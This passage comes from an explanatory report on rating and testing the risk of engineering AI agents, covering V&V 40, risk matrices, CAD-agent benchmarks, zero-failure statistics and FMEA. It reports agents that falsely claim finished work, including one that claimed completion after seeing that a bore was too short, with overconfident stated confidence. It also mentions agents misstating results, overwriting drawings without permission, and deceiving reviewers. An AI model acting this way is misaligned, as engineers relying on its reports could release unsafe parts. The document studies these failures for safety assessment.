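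Low autonomy can even make people less attentive. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a comparison of scales and benchmarks, lists over-reliance as a risk at level 1 of one widely cited autonomy scale. A company can test its reviewers by inserting known errors into 20 old reports and mixing these with sound ones. Reviewers who catch 18 of the 20 flawed reports reach the 90% that ISO 26262 uses for C2. But with so few reports, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, so the company would have to repeat the test before relying on the result.

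### Influence instead of autonomy: ASME V&V 40

Even before language models, simulation engineers had to decide how much evidence a computer model needs before anyone relies on it. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for simulations of medical devices. Its users first define the context of use, meaning what the simulation will help decide. They then rate the model's risk by combining its influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong one.

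Slides on the IMAG Wiki, a US site about biomedical modelling, give the example of a flow simulation that predicts blood damage and clotting in a heart valve or blood pump. The simulation's influence is high if the manufacturer relies on it alone and lower if laboratory tests also inform the decision. The resulting risk determines how much verification and validation the simulation needs. If the team cannot provide enough evidence, it can narrow the context of use, for example by using the simulation only to choose which version of the device to test. The same two ratings appear in guidance for medicines manufacturing, such as CMAC's *Stage 3*, and in a paper on simulation credibility by the industry association prostep ivip (2024).

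The consequence of a wrong decision is close to what Otten and colleagues call impact, but influence differs from their autonomy rating. The bracket can show how far the ratings diverge.

| Arrangement | Autonomy (FZI) | Influence (V&V 40) |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer signs the agent's report, and nobody tests the bracket | Level 2, supervised | High, because the agent's analysis is the only evidence |
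| Nobody reviews the report, but the workshop runs a pump on every bracket before delivery | Level 3, fully automated | Lower, because the test also informs the decision |

The FZI framework gives the tested bracket the higher autonomy level, even though only the test could reveal the resonance. For this error, asking about influence leads to the better decision. An engineer's signature adds little evidence if the engineer has read only the agent's own report.

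V&V 40 does not fully apply to agents. Analysts can validate a flow model and reuse it within the same limits, but an agent may write a new analysis for each part, with new assumptions. Validating its analysis of one bracket therefore gives little assurance about its analysis of the next.

In *Trustworthiness in Simulation*, Szabó raises a more basic objection to the ASME standards and similar ones from NASA. He argues that they require evidence that a team carried out suitable checks, but not that the predictions are reliable enough for the decision. Szabó writes for a company that sells simulation software, but his objection is reasonable and also applies to the FZI framework. Otten and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet measure how mature a particular application is.

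### Objections to risk matrices

Matrices that turn two ratings into a colour are common in safety work, and risk analysts have criticised them for years. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) pointed out that little rigorous research had tested whether they improve decisions. The first limitation he lists is poor resolution. According to Cox, as quoted by the risk practitioner Julian Talbot, a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. In the FZI matrix, an unreviewed pump bracket and an unreviewed part for an aircraft's flight controls both count as high risk, so the class does not help a company decide which to examine first.

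A matrix can also give the smaller risk the higher rating. Suppose the boundary between low and medium likelihood is 1%, and every loss between €10,000 and €1 million counts as medium. An error with a 0.9% chance of costing €900,000 has an expected cost of €8,100. An error with a 1.1% chance of costing €11,000 has an expected cost of only €121, but it gets the higher rating because its likelihood is above 1%.

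Multiplying the ratings creates another problem because the ranking can depend on which end of the scale is worst. A review of 30 papers that recommend risk matrices, summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), found no agreed standard for using the scores. On a scale where 5 is worst, a falling pump might score 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, and a leaking hose 2 and 3. The products are 5 and 6, so the hose ranks first. If the company numbers the same scales so that 1 is worst, the pump scores 5 × 1 = 5 and the hose 4 × 3 = 12. The lowest product is now the most urgent, so the pump ranks first, although neither hazard has changed.

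The FZI matrix avoids this error because it does not multiply scores. However, neither of its axes measures likelihood, so nobody can check a class against failure data. Adding more scales means combining scores arithmetically again. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on up to twelve dimensions and averages the scores. Eleven scores of 1 and a single 3 average about 1.2, which looks harmless, so the final rating also uses the highest single score.

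Two assessors can also reasonably disagree about a rating, such as whether the summary of a bolting standard has low or medium impact. According to Electronic Design, even ISO 26262 leaves room for judgement, because its definition of C2 does not specify which drivers it means or how often "usually" is. A company can reduce the disagreement by keeping a list of uses it has already rated, with the reasons.

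*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems with risk matrices and recommends replacing them with fully quantitative methods. Quantifying the risk of an engineering agent can take hundreds of test runs for a single task. A company with forty uses of language models cannot test them all this thoroughly before deciding where to start.

Defenders usually describe a matrix as only a first screening. Julian Talbot (2018) argues that matrices prompt discussion, make priorities more consistent and direct attention to the highest risks, though he warns that inexperienced or biased users can get misleading ratings from them. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis, acknowledges the weaknesses of matrices but still uses an adapted one, partly because it is easy to understand. Cox himself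 advises using matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements behind the ratings.

The defence holds if the company treats the two kinds of screening error differently. Putting a use in too high a class leads to some unnecessary validation, but a use put in too low a class may never be reviewed again. Assessors should therefore move doubtful cases up a class and re-examine a few minimal-risk uses each year. The screening only has to determine whether the bracket agent's use needs a detailed analysis, which it does at any level of autonomy because the pump hangs above a walkway.

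## Measuring how often a CAD agent is wrong without saying so

A detailed analysis of the bracket agent needs an estimate of how often its output is wrong, especially how often it fails silently. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) measured this for agents that write CAD programs.

### Thirteen tasks and 122 checks

The agents worked on 13 written tasks. Five required a part with one main feature, such as a washer or a flange with a ring of bolt holes. Six required a part with several features, such as a stepped shaft or an L-bracket. The other two required the agent to change an existing CAD program, for example by enlarging a bore without exceeding a limit on the part's volume.

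The agent wrote its program in Python, and separate software ran it and measured the resulting solid. CAD software stores exact surfaces, so it can report a hole's diameter, depth and position without anyone judging a picture. Rodrigues and colleagues translated the written requirements into 122 checks of dimensions, holes, volume, centre of mass and similar properties, each with a published tolerance. They also wrote a correct solution for every task and confirmed that it passed all the checks.

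An attempt is a silent failure if the program produces a valid solid, the agent claims to be finished, and at least one check fails. A crash does not count, because the engineer would notice it. A wrong part also does not count if the agent never claims to have finished it.

The four models tested were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max. Each model attempted each of the 13 tasks three times in each of three set-ups, for 156 attempts per set-up (4 × 13 × 3).

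- **Single attempt.** The agent wrote the program once and never saw the result.
- **Measure, then claim.** The agent received the measurements of its solid after each version and could correct the program. It did not learn the tolerances or whether any check had passed. If it claimed completion while submitting new code, the software rejected the claim until the agent had seen the measurements of that code.
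- **Planner, coder and checker.** Three roles divided the work, and the checker judged the part from the same measurements. All three roles ran on the same model, so they could share a misreading of the specification.

### Results

| | Single attempt | Measure, then claim | Planner, coder and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct parts, of 156 | 100 | 121 | 96 |
| Claims of completion | 153 | 126 | 89 |
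| Share of claims that were correct (claim precision) | 64.1% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Silent failures | 22 (14.1%) | 5 (3.2%) | 4 (2.6%) |

In single attempts, the agents claimed completion almost every time. In 33 of the 153 cases, the program had not produced a valid solid, which an engineer would discover on opening the file. The other 120 parts were valid solids that the agents called finished, but 22 of them (18%) were wrong. When the agents had to see measurements first, this error rate was 4%.

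The rates are uncertain because there were only 13 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the 14.1% rate runs from 5.8% to 24.4%. The difference between the set-ups is better established. When Rodrigues and colleagues compared attempts by the same model on the same task, the measurements and the rule on claims removed 18 silent failures and introduced one.

The three-role team made equally reliable claims but finished fewer parts. In 53 of its attempts, it never produced a valid solid. Rodrigues and colleagues attribute this to the coder receiving the checker's comments instead of the original error messages. The checker also held back 11 correct parts. The simpler set-up delivered 121 correct parts with a valid claim, compared with 85 from the three-role team.

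The improvement could have come from the measurements or from the rule that the agent must see them before claiming completion. Rodrigues and colleagues therefore repeated the second set-up with the same measurements but without the rule. Silent failures rose from 5 to 14, and claim precision fell to 67.6%, barely better than in single attempts. The effect on claim precision is clear, but the difference in silent failures could be chance (p = 0.056). One model, Qwen, had more silent failures with the rule (two) than without it (none). For two of the four models, the runs without the rule took place three months later, so a change by the supplier may explain part of the difference. Even so, a company choosing a CAD agent should ask whether the software accepts a completion claim for geometry that the agent has not measured.

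The rule cannot make an agent act on what it sees. DeepSeek designed a flanged bushing, a sleeve with a collar, whose bore should have been 30 mm long but stopped after 15 mm. The agent received this measurement, noted that the bore was half the required length, and claimed to be finished anyway. A few lines of code comparing the two lengths would have blocked the part.

### Confidence that does not separate good parts from bad

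The agents also stated how likely it was that their part met every requirement. In single attempts the average was 0.97, although only 64% of the parts were correct. To measure such gaps, statisticians sort the attempts into groups by stated confidence and calculate the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) · |c_g − s_g|,

where n_g is the number of attempts in a group, N the total, c_g the group's average confidence and s_g its share of correct parts. An error of 0 is perfect. The single attempts scored 0.32, the attempts with measurements and the rule 0.09, and the three roles 0.11.

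An agent can have a low calibration error even if its stated confidence doesn't help reviewers decide which parts to check. An agent that is right 95% of the time and always states 0.95 has an error of 0, but its confidence is the same for good and bad parts. Rodrigues and colleagues therefore also calculated how often a correct attempt had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. With measurements and the rule, this figure rose from 0.72 to 0.98 for Haiku and from 0.65 to 0.83 for DeepSeek. For Qwen it fell from 0.65 to 0.50, because Qwen stated a confidence of 1.0 whatever the result.

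Across all set-ups, the silent failures had an average stated confidence of 0.93. A company that reviewed only parts with confidence below 0.9 would miss many of them.

### Errors in the grading

The first version of the checks was too lenient. It accepted a plate with holes 5 mm deep in 8 mm material, although the holes should have gone all the way through. After an engineering review, Rodrigues and colleagues tightened the checks and regraded 519 stored attempts. Eighteen verdicts changed from pass to fail, and none changed from fail to pass. Seventeen of the 18 were silent failures, more than a third of the 48 silent failures in that collection. Checks find only the errors someone thought to measure, so gaps in them make an agent look better than it is.

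A mechanical engineer then judged 81 of the parts without seeing the grader's verdicts. He was a co-author but had written neither the specifications nor the grader. He and the grader agreed on 67 parts, or 83%. Because two judges agree on some parts by luck, researchers often report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, here about 52%. Kappa was 0.64, below the target of 0.8 that the team had set in its study plan.

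Ten of the 14 disagreements concerned the L-bracket. Its specification gave a base of 60 × 40 mm and a wall 8 mm thick, but did not make clear whether the wall stood within the 40 mm or added to it. The grader expected an overall depth of 40 mm, while the engineer read it as 48 mm. Standard practice supports the grader, but if a practising engineer can read the text differently, whoever wrote the specification is partly to blame for a "wrong" part. The same ambiguity could put the pump bracket's holes 10 mm out of place if its specification gave the length of the horizontal leg without saying whether this included the 10 mm upright.

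Without the L-bracket, the rates are lower but the three setups still differ. On the other 12 tasks, the agents had 16 silent failures in 144 single attempts (11.1%), two when they had to see measurements first (1.4%), and none with the three roles. The engineer disagreed with four more verdicts on these tasks, and in each case passed a part that the grader had failed. Three of those four parts had been counted as silent failures.

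The choice of tolerances made little difference. Halving them all changed no verdicts, and quadrupling them turned only seven of the 22 silent failures in single attempts into passes. Most of the errors were therefore large, such as a missing recess for a screw head, rather than dimensions a few tenths of a millimetre off.

### How far the result reaches

All the parts were simple, and none had to fit with another. Two tasks, the L-bracket and a plate with recessed holes, produced 19 of the 31 silent failures across the three set-ups, so a different set of parts could have given very different rates. The study is also a preprint, and its only expert judge is one of its authors.

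Most of the runs date from June 2026 and include no model from OpenAI or Google. Stronger models were available by late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, which Starostina and colleagues used for the stent. Better models may well make fewer silent errors, since in single attempts 37% of the valid parts that DeepSeek claimed as finished were wrong, compared with 10% of Sonnet's. However, models may make more errors on unusual parts than on washers and flanges, which are common in their training data.

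Nobody tested whether engineers would have caught the faulty parts. A workshop that measures the first finished part against an independent drawing would find a misplaced ring of bolt holes. But if the inspector takes the dimensions from the agent's own CAD model, the part will match and pass inspection.

The pump bracket would also pass every check of this kind, because it meets its specification and fails only through vibration.

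### Testing whether the parts carry their loads

Finite-element analysis can test how a design behaves under load, as well as whether its dimensions are right. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, May 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind with 50 engineering briefs, 20 for single parts and 30 for assemblies. The agent delivers a CAD file and labels the surfaces where loads and supports act. The evaluation software then creates a mesh, runs the open-source solver CalculiX and compares the results with numerical limits. In one brief, for the tubular frame of an off-road vehicle, the stress must stay below 246.7 MPa, the frame may move by at most 25 mm at the driver's helmet, and it must not buckle below 1.5 times the rollover load.

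Son and colleagues tested two OpenAI and two Anthropic models, each at two levels of reasoning effort. None of the 400 first attempts met all of its brief's requirements, and the best configuration met about 19% of the requirements on average. After one round of feedback from the analysis, one of 400 revised designs passed. With up to ten attempts and increasingly detailed feedback, GPT-5.5 met every requirement in nine of the 50 briefs, taking an average of 68 minutes per brief.

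The 0 out of 400 result does not mean that all 400 designs were dangerous. In three of the nine eventual successes, the physics was already mostly right, and the agent only had to add names or mass data that the evaluation software needed. Other failures were physical. For example, a steel column was too slender and failed its compression, bending and deflection limits until the agent redesigned it as a braced box column. An assessor using such a benchmark should sort the failures by cause before counting them.

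The benchmark does not count how often an agent wrongly claimed success, so it gives no silent-failure rate. Because of the cost, Son and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, and they report no confidence intervals. An exact 95% interval for nine successes in 50 would run from about 9% to 31%, even if the briefs were a random sample of engineering work.

A later benchmark distinguishes more clearly between analyses that stop early and analyses that finish with a wrong answer. In *CADEngBench*, Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera (2026) asked eight models to design 300 parts each. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced valid solids, and 58% of those broke at least one stated requirement. In 1,809 attempts at a finite-element comparison, the solver failed only five times. Another 573 stopped earlier because the software could not create the mesh or apply the loads and supports. In 554,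 the analysis finished but the part exceeded a limit or behaved differently from the reference part, so anyone who took a completed analysis as a sign of a sound design would have accepted them.

One of the generated parts also shows why testing a design once may not be enough. The agent had linked the bolt circle and the base of a cone to the flange radius. At the smallest radius, the stress was 3.43 MPa, compared with 1.15 MPa in the reference part. When Singh and colleagues varied a dimension, the verdict changed in 22 of 435 comparable cases. The models they tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were no longer the newest, and each had only one try.

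### What a test without failures proves

Suppose the bracket manufacturer tests its own agent on n jobs and finds no silent failure. The bound that Pradas-Gómez and colleagues used for successful runs then gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications. It states the rule for more than 30 cases because the rule is too pessimistic for very small numbers. For ten trials without an error, the rule gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

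A limit of 1% therefore requires about 300 trials with no failures. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so reaching 1% would take about 475 trials. With two failures, it would take about 630.

Smaller run counts in the engineering literature often rest on extra assumptions. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites a source according to which 14 runs may be enough to demonstrate 90% reliability with 90% confidence. The exact formula, with 0.10 in place of 0.05, requires 22. Engineers can sometimes justify fewer runs for a machine part because they know how such parts wear, but there is no comparable knowledge about a language model's errors.

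The trials must also be independent. Sonnet made no errors in its 39 attempts with measurements and the rule, which suggests an upper limit of about 7%. But these were 13 tasks repeated three times, and an agent that understands a task once will probably understand it again. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of repetitions per task and ρ the correlation between them. If the repetitions always gave the same result (ρ = 1), the 39 attempts would count as only 13, and the upper limit would be about 21%. The manufacturer therefore needs 300 different jobs, drawn at random from its real work, rather than 300 runs of the pump bracket. Where this is impossible, methods such as those in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) give more cautious limits, with examples from nuclear power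 plants and self-driving cars.

The claim weakens further if the checks find only a share d of the failures, because the limit then rises from 3/n to 3/(n·d). The original checks by Rodrigues and colleagues had found 31 of the 48 silent failures known after the regrading, or 65%. At that detection rate, 300 trials with no detected failures would support a limit of about 1.5% instead of 1%.

The manufacturer also has to decide in advance when to stop testing. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the team restarts the count after every failure, it has about an even chance of reaching 300 within 14 attempts, even though the agent has not improved. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed a limit that remains valid however often the team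 looks at the results.

Their limit applies to the chance that the next job fails in a way nobody has yet seen. A simple estimate of this chance, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, is the number of failure types that occurred exactly once divided by the number of trials. If 200 bracket jobs revealed six such types, such as a hole on the wrong side or a wrong thread, the next job would have about a 3% chance of failing in a new way. Li and colleagues tried their method on records of programming agents and on synthetic data, but not on engineering tasks.

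### Changes that weaken the claim

The experiment supports Pradas-Gómez and colleagues' rule that every change calls for a new test. On the same 13 tasks, Sonnet designed 90% of the parts correctly in single attempts and DeepSeek 36%. Instructions and software rules also seem to matter, since there were 14 silent failures without the rule on claims and five with it. Rodrigues and colleagues used only one wording of the instructions in each set-up, so their data cannot show how much rephrasing an instruction would change the results.

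The software around the model also affects the results. Son and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning level in two agent programs. On the first attempt, it met 8.3% of the requirements for assemblies in Codex and 13.9% in OpenCode. Part of this gap may be due to chance, since they did not repeat the runs, but a company should not assume that a supplier's figures apply to its own installation.

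A different mix of tasks changes the rate even if the agent stays the same. The overall rate is the weighted average

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ,

where each w is a type of task's share of the work and each r its failure rate. In the set-up with measurements and the rule, the agents had three silent failures in 12 attempts at the L-bracket (25%) and two in 144 attempts at everything else (1.4%). L-brackets were one task in 13, which gives the reported 3.2%. If they made up half of a company's work, the same agents would have a rate of about 13%. The 25% rests on 12 attempts at an ambiguous task, so the figure only illustrates the calculation, but it shows how much a supplier's average can hide.

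After each change, the manufacturer could run the old and new versions on the same jobs and examine every job on which their verdicts differ. This would reveal a deterioration sooner than comparing two separate averages. If the new version completes 60 varied jobs without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would again take about 300 jobs without a failure.

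## Listing failures step by step: failure mode and effects analysis

The bracket manufacturer cannot tell from the agent's overall failure rate which step to repair. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the specific ways each step can go wrong (its failure modes), along with their causes, effects and existing checks. The team then rates each entry and decides where to act first.

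The method comes from a 1949 US military procedure that sorted failures by their consequences for the mission and for safety, according to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025). Ford brought the method into the car industry in the 1970s (Barsalou, 2022, *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*). Hospitals now use it too.

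### From steps to ratings

Suppliers to both German and North American car makers long had to follow two different sets of FMEA instructions. That ended when the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG, 2019) and the German car industry association (VDA) released a joint handbook. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (VDA QMC, 2023), a brochure from VDA's quality centre, outlines the handbook's seven steps.

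The team first sets the boundaries of the analysis. It then breaks the process into steps and writes down the function of each step, meaning what the step should achieve. For the bracket agent, one function is "apply the shock load of 980 newtons to the surface that carries the pump". The team can derive failure modes almost mechanically from a function stated this precisely. The agent may apply no load, a load of the wrong size, or the right load to the wrong surface. After listing the failures, the team rates the risks, chooses measures and documents the results.

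A design FMEA examines a product, and a process FMEA examines the work that produces it. In a design FMEA of the bracket, the failure mode would be a cracked plate and the cause resonance. In a process FMEA of the agent, the crack is an effect, the failure mode is the missing vibration analysis, and the cause is a form without a field for the running speed. Barsalou points out that the same event can be a cause, a mode or an effect, depending on where in the chain the team looks. A process FMEA suits the agent better because the agent will design many parts and may repeat its mistakes across them.

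Every entry gets three ratings from 1 to 10. Severity measures how serious the effect is, and 10 means danger to a person. Occurrence measures how often the cause arises despite preventive measures. Detection measures how likely the existing checks are to miss the error, from 1 (they will almost certainly catch it) to 10 (they will almost certainly miss it).

### Six ways the bracket agent can fail

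The bracket and the ratings in this table are invented. S, O and D stand for severity, occurrence and detection. The product is the three ratings multiplied together, and the priority comes from the 2019 handbook.

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing check | S / O / D | Product | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong units | Agent enters the pump's 20 kg as 20 newtons | Stress appears ten times too low, so the plate may be far too thin | Engineer's hand calculation | 10 / 5 / 2 | 100 | High |
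| Missing load case | Form has no field for running speed | Resonance cracks the bracket and the pump falls | None for vibration | 10 / 7 / 10 | 700 | High |
| Wrong boundary condition | Agent fixes the whole back face instead of four bolts | Analysis misses the bending of the upright leg, which may fail | Engineer looks at a picture of the supports | 10 / 6 / 6 | 360 | High |
| Coarse mesh | Agent keeps the default element size | Corner stress appears a quarter too low, so the margin is smaller than reported | Hand calculation, which ignores the corner | 5 / 7 / 7 | 245 | Medium |
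| Outdated standard | Document store still holds a withdrawn edition | Customer returns the drawing | Engineer compares edition numbers | 4 / 5 / 4 | 80 | Low |
| Misstated result | Agent copies the stress from an earlier run | Engineer releases a bracket that failed its last analysis | Engineer compares the report with the solver's output | 10 / 4 / 3 | 120 | High |

The detection rating for wrong units depends on who does the hand calculation. If the simulation uses 20 newtons instead of the pump's real weight of 196 newtons, the peak stress falls from 80 to about 8 MPa. An agent told to save weight could then thin the plate to 2.6 mm, which would bring it close to yielding under the pump's weight alone. An engineer who takes the load from the specification gets 47 MPa for the original plate and will notice the discrepancy. If the agent does the hand calculation with the same wrong load,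 it gets about 5 MPa, which seems to agree with the simulation, so the detection rating should be 9 rather than 2.

The outdated standard has a low priority only because it governs the drawing's layout. If it governed bolt strength, the severity would be 10 and the priority High. The team should put the two cases on separate rows.

The table includes the missing load case only because someone thought of it. FMEA has no step that would reveal vibration to a team that has never mounted a pump, which is one reason Barsalou recommends drawing the team from different roles and departments. Younus and colleagues review attempts to automate parts of the analysis with language models. This could save a lot of work, since an FMEA can have hundreds of rows, but a model that overlooked vibration in the design may overlook it in the table too.

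### The trouble with multiplying

For decades, teams multiplied the three ratings in each row to get a risk priority number from 1 to 1,000, then worked down from the highest number until time or money ran out. In the bracket table, they would deal with the coarse mesh (245) before the misstated result (120) and the wrong units (100), although only the last two could kill someone.

The product gives all three ratings equal weight, so a potentially fatal fault can score low if it is rare and easy to detect. A deadly fault rated 9 × 2 × 3 scores 54, while a minor one rated 3 × 6 × 6 scores 108. *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual Is a Major Advance* (Levinson, 2020), a Quality Digest article, compares faults rated 10/8/3 and 3/8/10, which both score 240. The second annoys many customers, while the few cases of the first that escape detection can be fatal. The older practice partly addressed this problem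 by requiring attention to any fault with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product.

The 2019 handbook replaced the product with an action priority, which the team looks up in a table. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International (2021) has since added the method to its own FMEA standard, J1739. Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a help page for FMEA software, reproduces the full table. For severities of 9 and 10 it reads:

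| Occurrence | Detection 7–10 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 6–7 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | High | High | High | Medium |
| 2–3 | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

For a High-priority row, the team must improve the controls or document why the existing ones are acceptable. It should do one or the other for a Medium-priority row, and may leave a Low-priority row as it is. Levinson's two faults now get different priorities, High for the deadly one and Medium for the annoying one.

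However, the new table rates both the deadly fault (9/2/3) and the minor fault (3/6/6) Low. The deadly fault no longer ranks below the minor one, but under the older rule for severities of 9 and 10 it would at least have received attention, so a careful company would keep that rule alongside the table.

In the table, a one-point change in a rating can also change the priority sharply. The misstated result, rated 10/4/3, has a High priority. If the team lowered its occurrence rating from 4 to 3, the priority would fall straight to Low.

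To see how the change affects the workload, Barsalou generated 10,000 combinations of ratings. The product was at least 100, a threshold he adopted only for the comparison, in 5,141 of them. Only 3,199 had a High priority, and 249 of these had products below 100, so a team using the threshold would have passed over them. Counting Medium priorities as well led to about as many actions as using the threshold. The simulation spread ratings evenly from 1 to 10, which real analyses do not do, so a company's own figures may be quite different.

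### Choosing measures

The missing load case needs action first under either method. The company could add the running speed to the specification form and make the agent stop when the field is empty, which might lower the occurrence rating from 7 to 4. It could also write a short script that calculates each bracket's natural frequency and compares it with the running speed, which might lower the detection rating from 10 to 2.

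The product then drops from 700 to 80, but the priority is still High because the failure remains deadly and an occurrence rating of 4 is not low enough. At an occurrence rating of 6 or more, better checks alone cannot bring a deadly failure below High, even if they reduce the detection rating to 1.

Reducing the severity takes a different design. A steel cable could hold the pump if the bracket broke, so the crack would stop the machine instead of injuring someone. With a severity of 6, the row would read 6/4/2 and the priority would be Low. In an example from Barsalou, a university planning student housing lowered the severity of high renovation costs from 7 to 3 by choosing interior rooms whose layout it could easily change.

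If a cable is impractical, the company can keep the High priority and write down why its controls are good enough. That may be a sound decision. Barsalou stresses that the action priority ranks the need for action and does not measure the risk.

### Versions for AI systems

Traditional lists of failure modes come from machines and production lines, so they have no entries for planning or memory. Several 2026 publications add them. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour in agents, lists flawed planning, such as misreading what the user wants or putting actions in the wrong order. It also lists correct tools called with wrong parameters and tool outputs accepted without checking. The bracket agent might enter a plate thickness of 1 mm instead of 10 mm. It might also accept a simulation in which the bracket does not move at all, which would suggest that the load never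 reached the part.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) contains the most complete proposal, an AI-FMEA that sorts failures into four levels. At the first level, the technical component, the bracket agent could give a wrong yield strength. At the second, its working loop, it could skip a check or rely on outdated memory. At the third, its conduct, it could overwrite a drawing it had no permission to change. The fourth level covers networks of agents and their governance. For example, one agent could leave out the running speed when summarising the customer's email for another.

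Pan and colleagues describe 12 failure modes, each with typical causes, warning signals and controls. For outdated memory, the signal is the repeated use of old or unsupported statements, and the controls include letting stored information expire. Some of the causes are human or organisational, including automation bias, weak control of changes and unclear rules about when to call in a person. A company could add a separate row for the last of these, covering the case where the agent reports a doubtful support condition but nobody is responsible for answering.

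The proposal has no ratings for severity, occurrence or detection, so it helps a team list failure modes but not rank them. It is also untested on engineering agents. The paper's case studies concern self-driving cars, a laboratory test of a classifier and a simulation of perception errors, and none applies the AI-FMEA table to an agent that uses tools.

Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) rate severity in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, but they call their ratings illustrative and have not validated them. They give a "high" rating, below "critical", to an agent that marks a task as complete without solving it. That rating is too low for a pump above a walkway and probably too high for a drawing of a cable clip. A company therefore cannot copy severities from a general list of agent failures.

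*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) tested one adaptation of FMEA, using its categories to sort alerts from a running agent so that people would see only the serious ones. The agent checked financial documents, not designs. In 220 runs on synthetic documents, the monitors raised 10,453 alerts, and the sorting rules sent 243 of them to people.

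The reduction is less impressive than it sounds because 220 of the 243 alerts came from a fault in the test software, which had counted hidden system files as documents. The rules used only severity, although the method also provides for probability and exposure, and severity depended largely on which monitor had raised the alert. Boston and colleagues also planted errors in 100 sets of documents, but the alerts looked the same with and without them, because the agent treated every document as an invoice and this constant fault hid the planted errors. Four of the five authors work for the company Reins AI, and the paper includes no data from real use.

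The bracket manufacturer can still learn from the hidden errors. If its agent fixes the whole back face in every analysis, all the results will be wrong in a similar way, and a rarer mistake will be hard to spot among them. The company should repair the constant fault first and then examine the agent again.

### Unknown rates, combined errors and new models

The occurrence column is the easiest to criticize. Younus and colleagues note that FMEA becomes speculative for new technology without a history of failures. Pan and colleagues add that incident reports cannot give a rate unless someone also records how many tasks the agents carried out.

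Testing can only partly fill the gap. iGrafx's *FMEA Risk Priority Ranking Reference* reproduces an older AIAG scale on which a rating of 6 means one failure in 80, a 4 means one in 2,000 and a 3 means one in 15,000. By the 3/n rule, 300 jobs without a particular kind of failure support a rating no better than 6. A 4 would take 6,000 such jobs, and a 3 would take 45,000, which is more than 22 years of work at 2,000 brackets a year.

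Levinson welcomes the new handbook's process because it is qualitative rather than quantitative, so a team can skip this arithmetic. Skipping it is risky when the team is rating an agent. The team might enter a 3 because the last 20 jobs went well, although that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

The priority table provides a better answer, at least for dangerous failures. At severities of 9 and 10, every occurrence rating from 4 to 10 gives a High priority unless the checks are almost certain to catch the error. The team therefore does not need to know whether the agent omits a load case once in 10 jobs or once in 1,000, and needs strong evidence only to claim an occurrence rating of 3 or lower.

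Very rare failures remain hard to score. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that learns to deceive its human reviewers, a failure with catastrophic severity, almost no chance of detection and an occurrence described as "low but non-zero". The priority is High if a team scores that occurrence as 2 but Low if it scores it as 1, and nobody has data that could decide between the two scores.

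Another objection is that FMEA considers one failure at a time. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), an empirical study of agent software, found that failures rarely stay within a single component. Two errors that are tolerable alone can also cause a failure together. Suppose the bracket's simulation shows a stress of 80 MPa, but a coarse mesh makes it understate the true value by a quarter. The true stress is then about 107 MPa, still below the limit of 120 MPa. A wrong boundary condition that understates the stress by a quarter has the same effect. If both errors occur and their effects multiply, the true stress is 80 / (0.75 × 0.75), or about 142 MPa, and the bracket misses its required safety factor, which neither error's row in the FMEA would show.

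To cover combinations of failures, a team can add rows for the handovers between steps, such as the transfer of the load from the specification to the simulation, and examine pairs of failures only where both errors affect the same number. This is more practical than adding a row for every pair, because six failure modes give a manageable 15 pairs but 100 give 4,950. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) takes a similar approach to groups of agents by first identifying how they work together and then listing the failures typical of that arrangement.

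Some accidents involve no broken component. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it. All three seem to have worked normally. Systems-theoretic process analysis suits such cases better than failure mode and effects analysis because it examines instructions and feedback instead of components.

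The last objection is that an FMEA describes the agent as it was when the analysis was written. Younus and colleagues report that many companies treat the document as a formality and do not keep it up to date. An outdated FMEA is a problem for a welding machine and a worse one for an agent, which needs new tests after every change of model.

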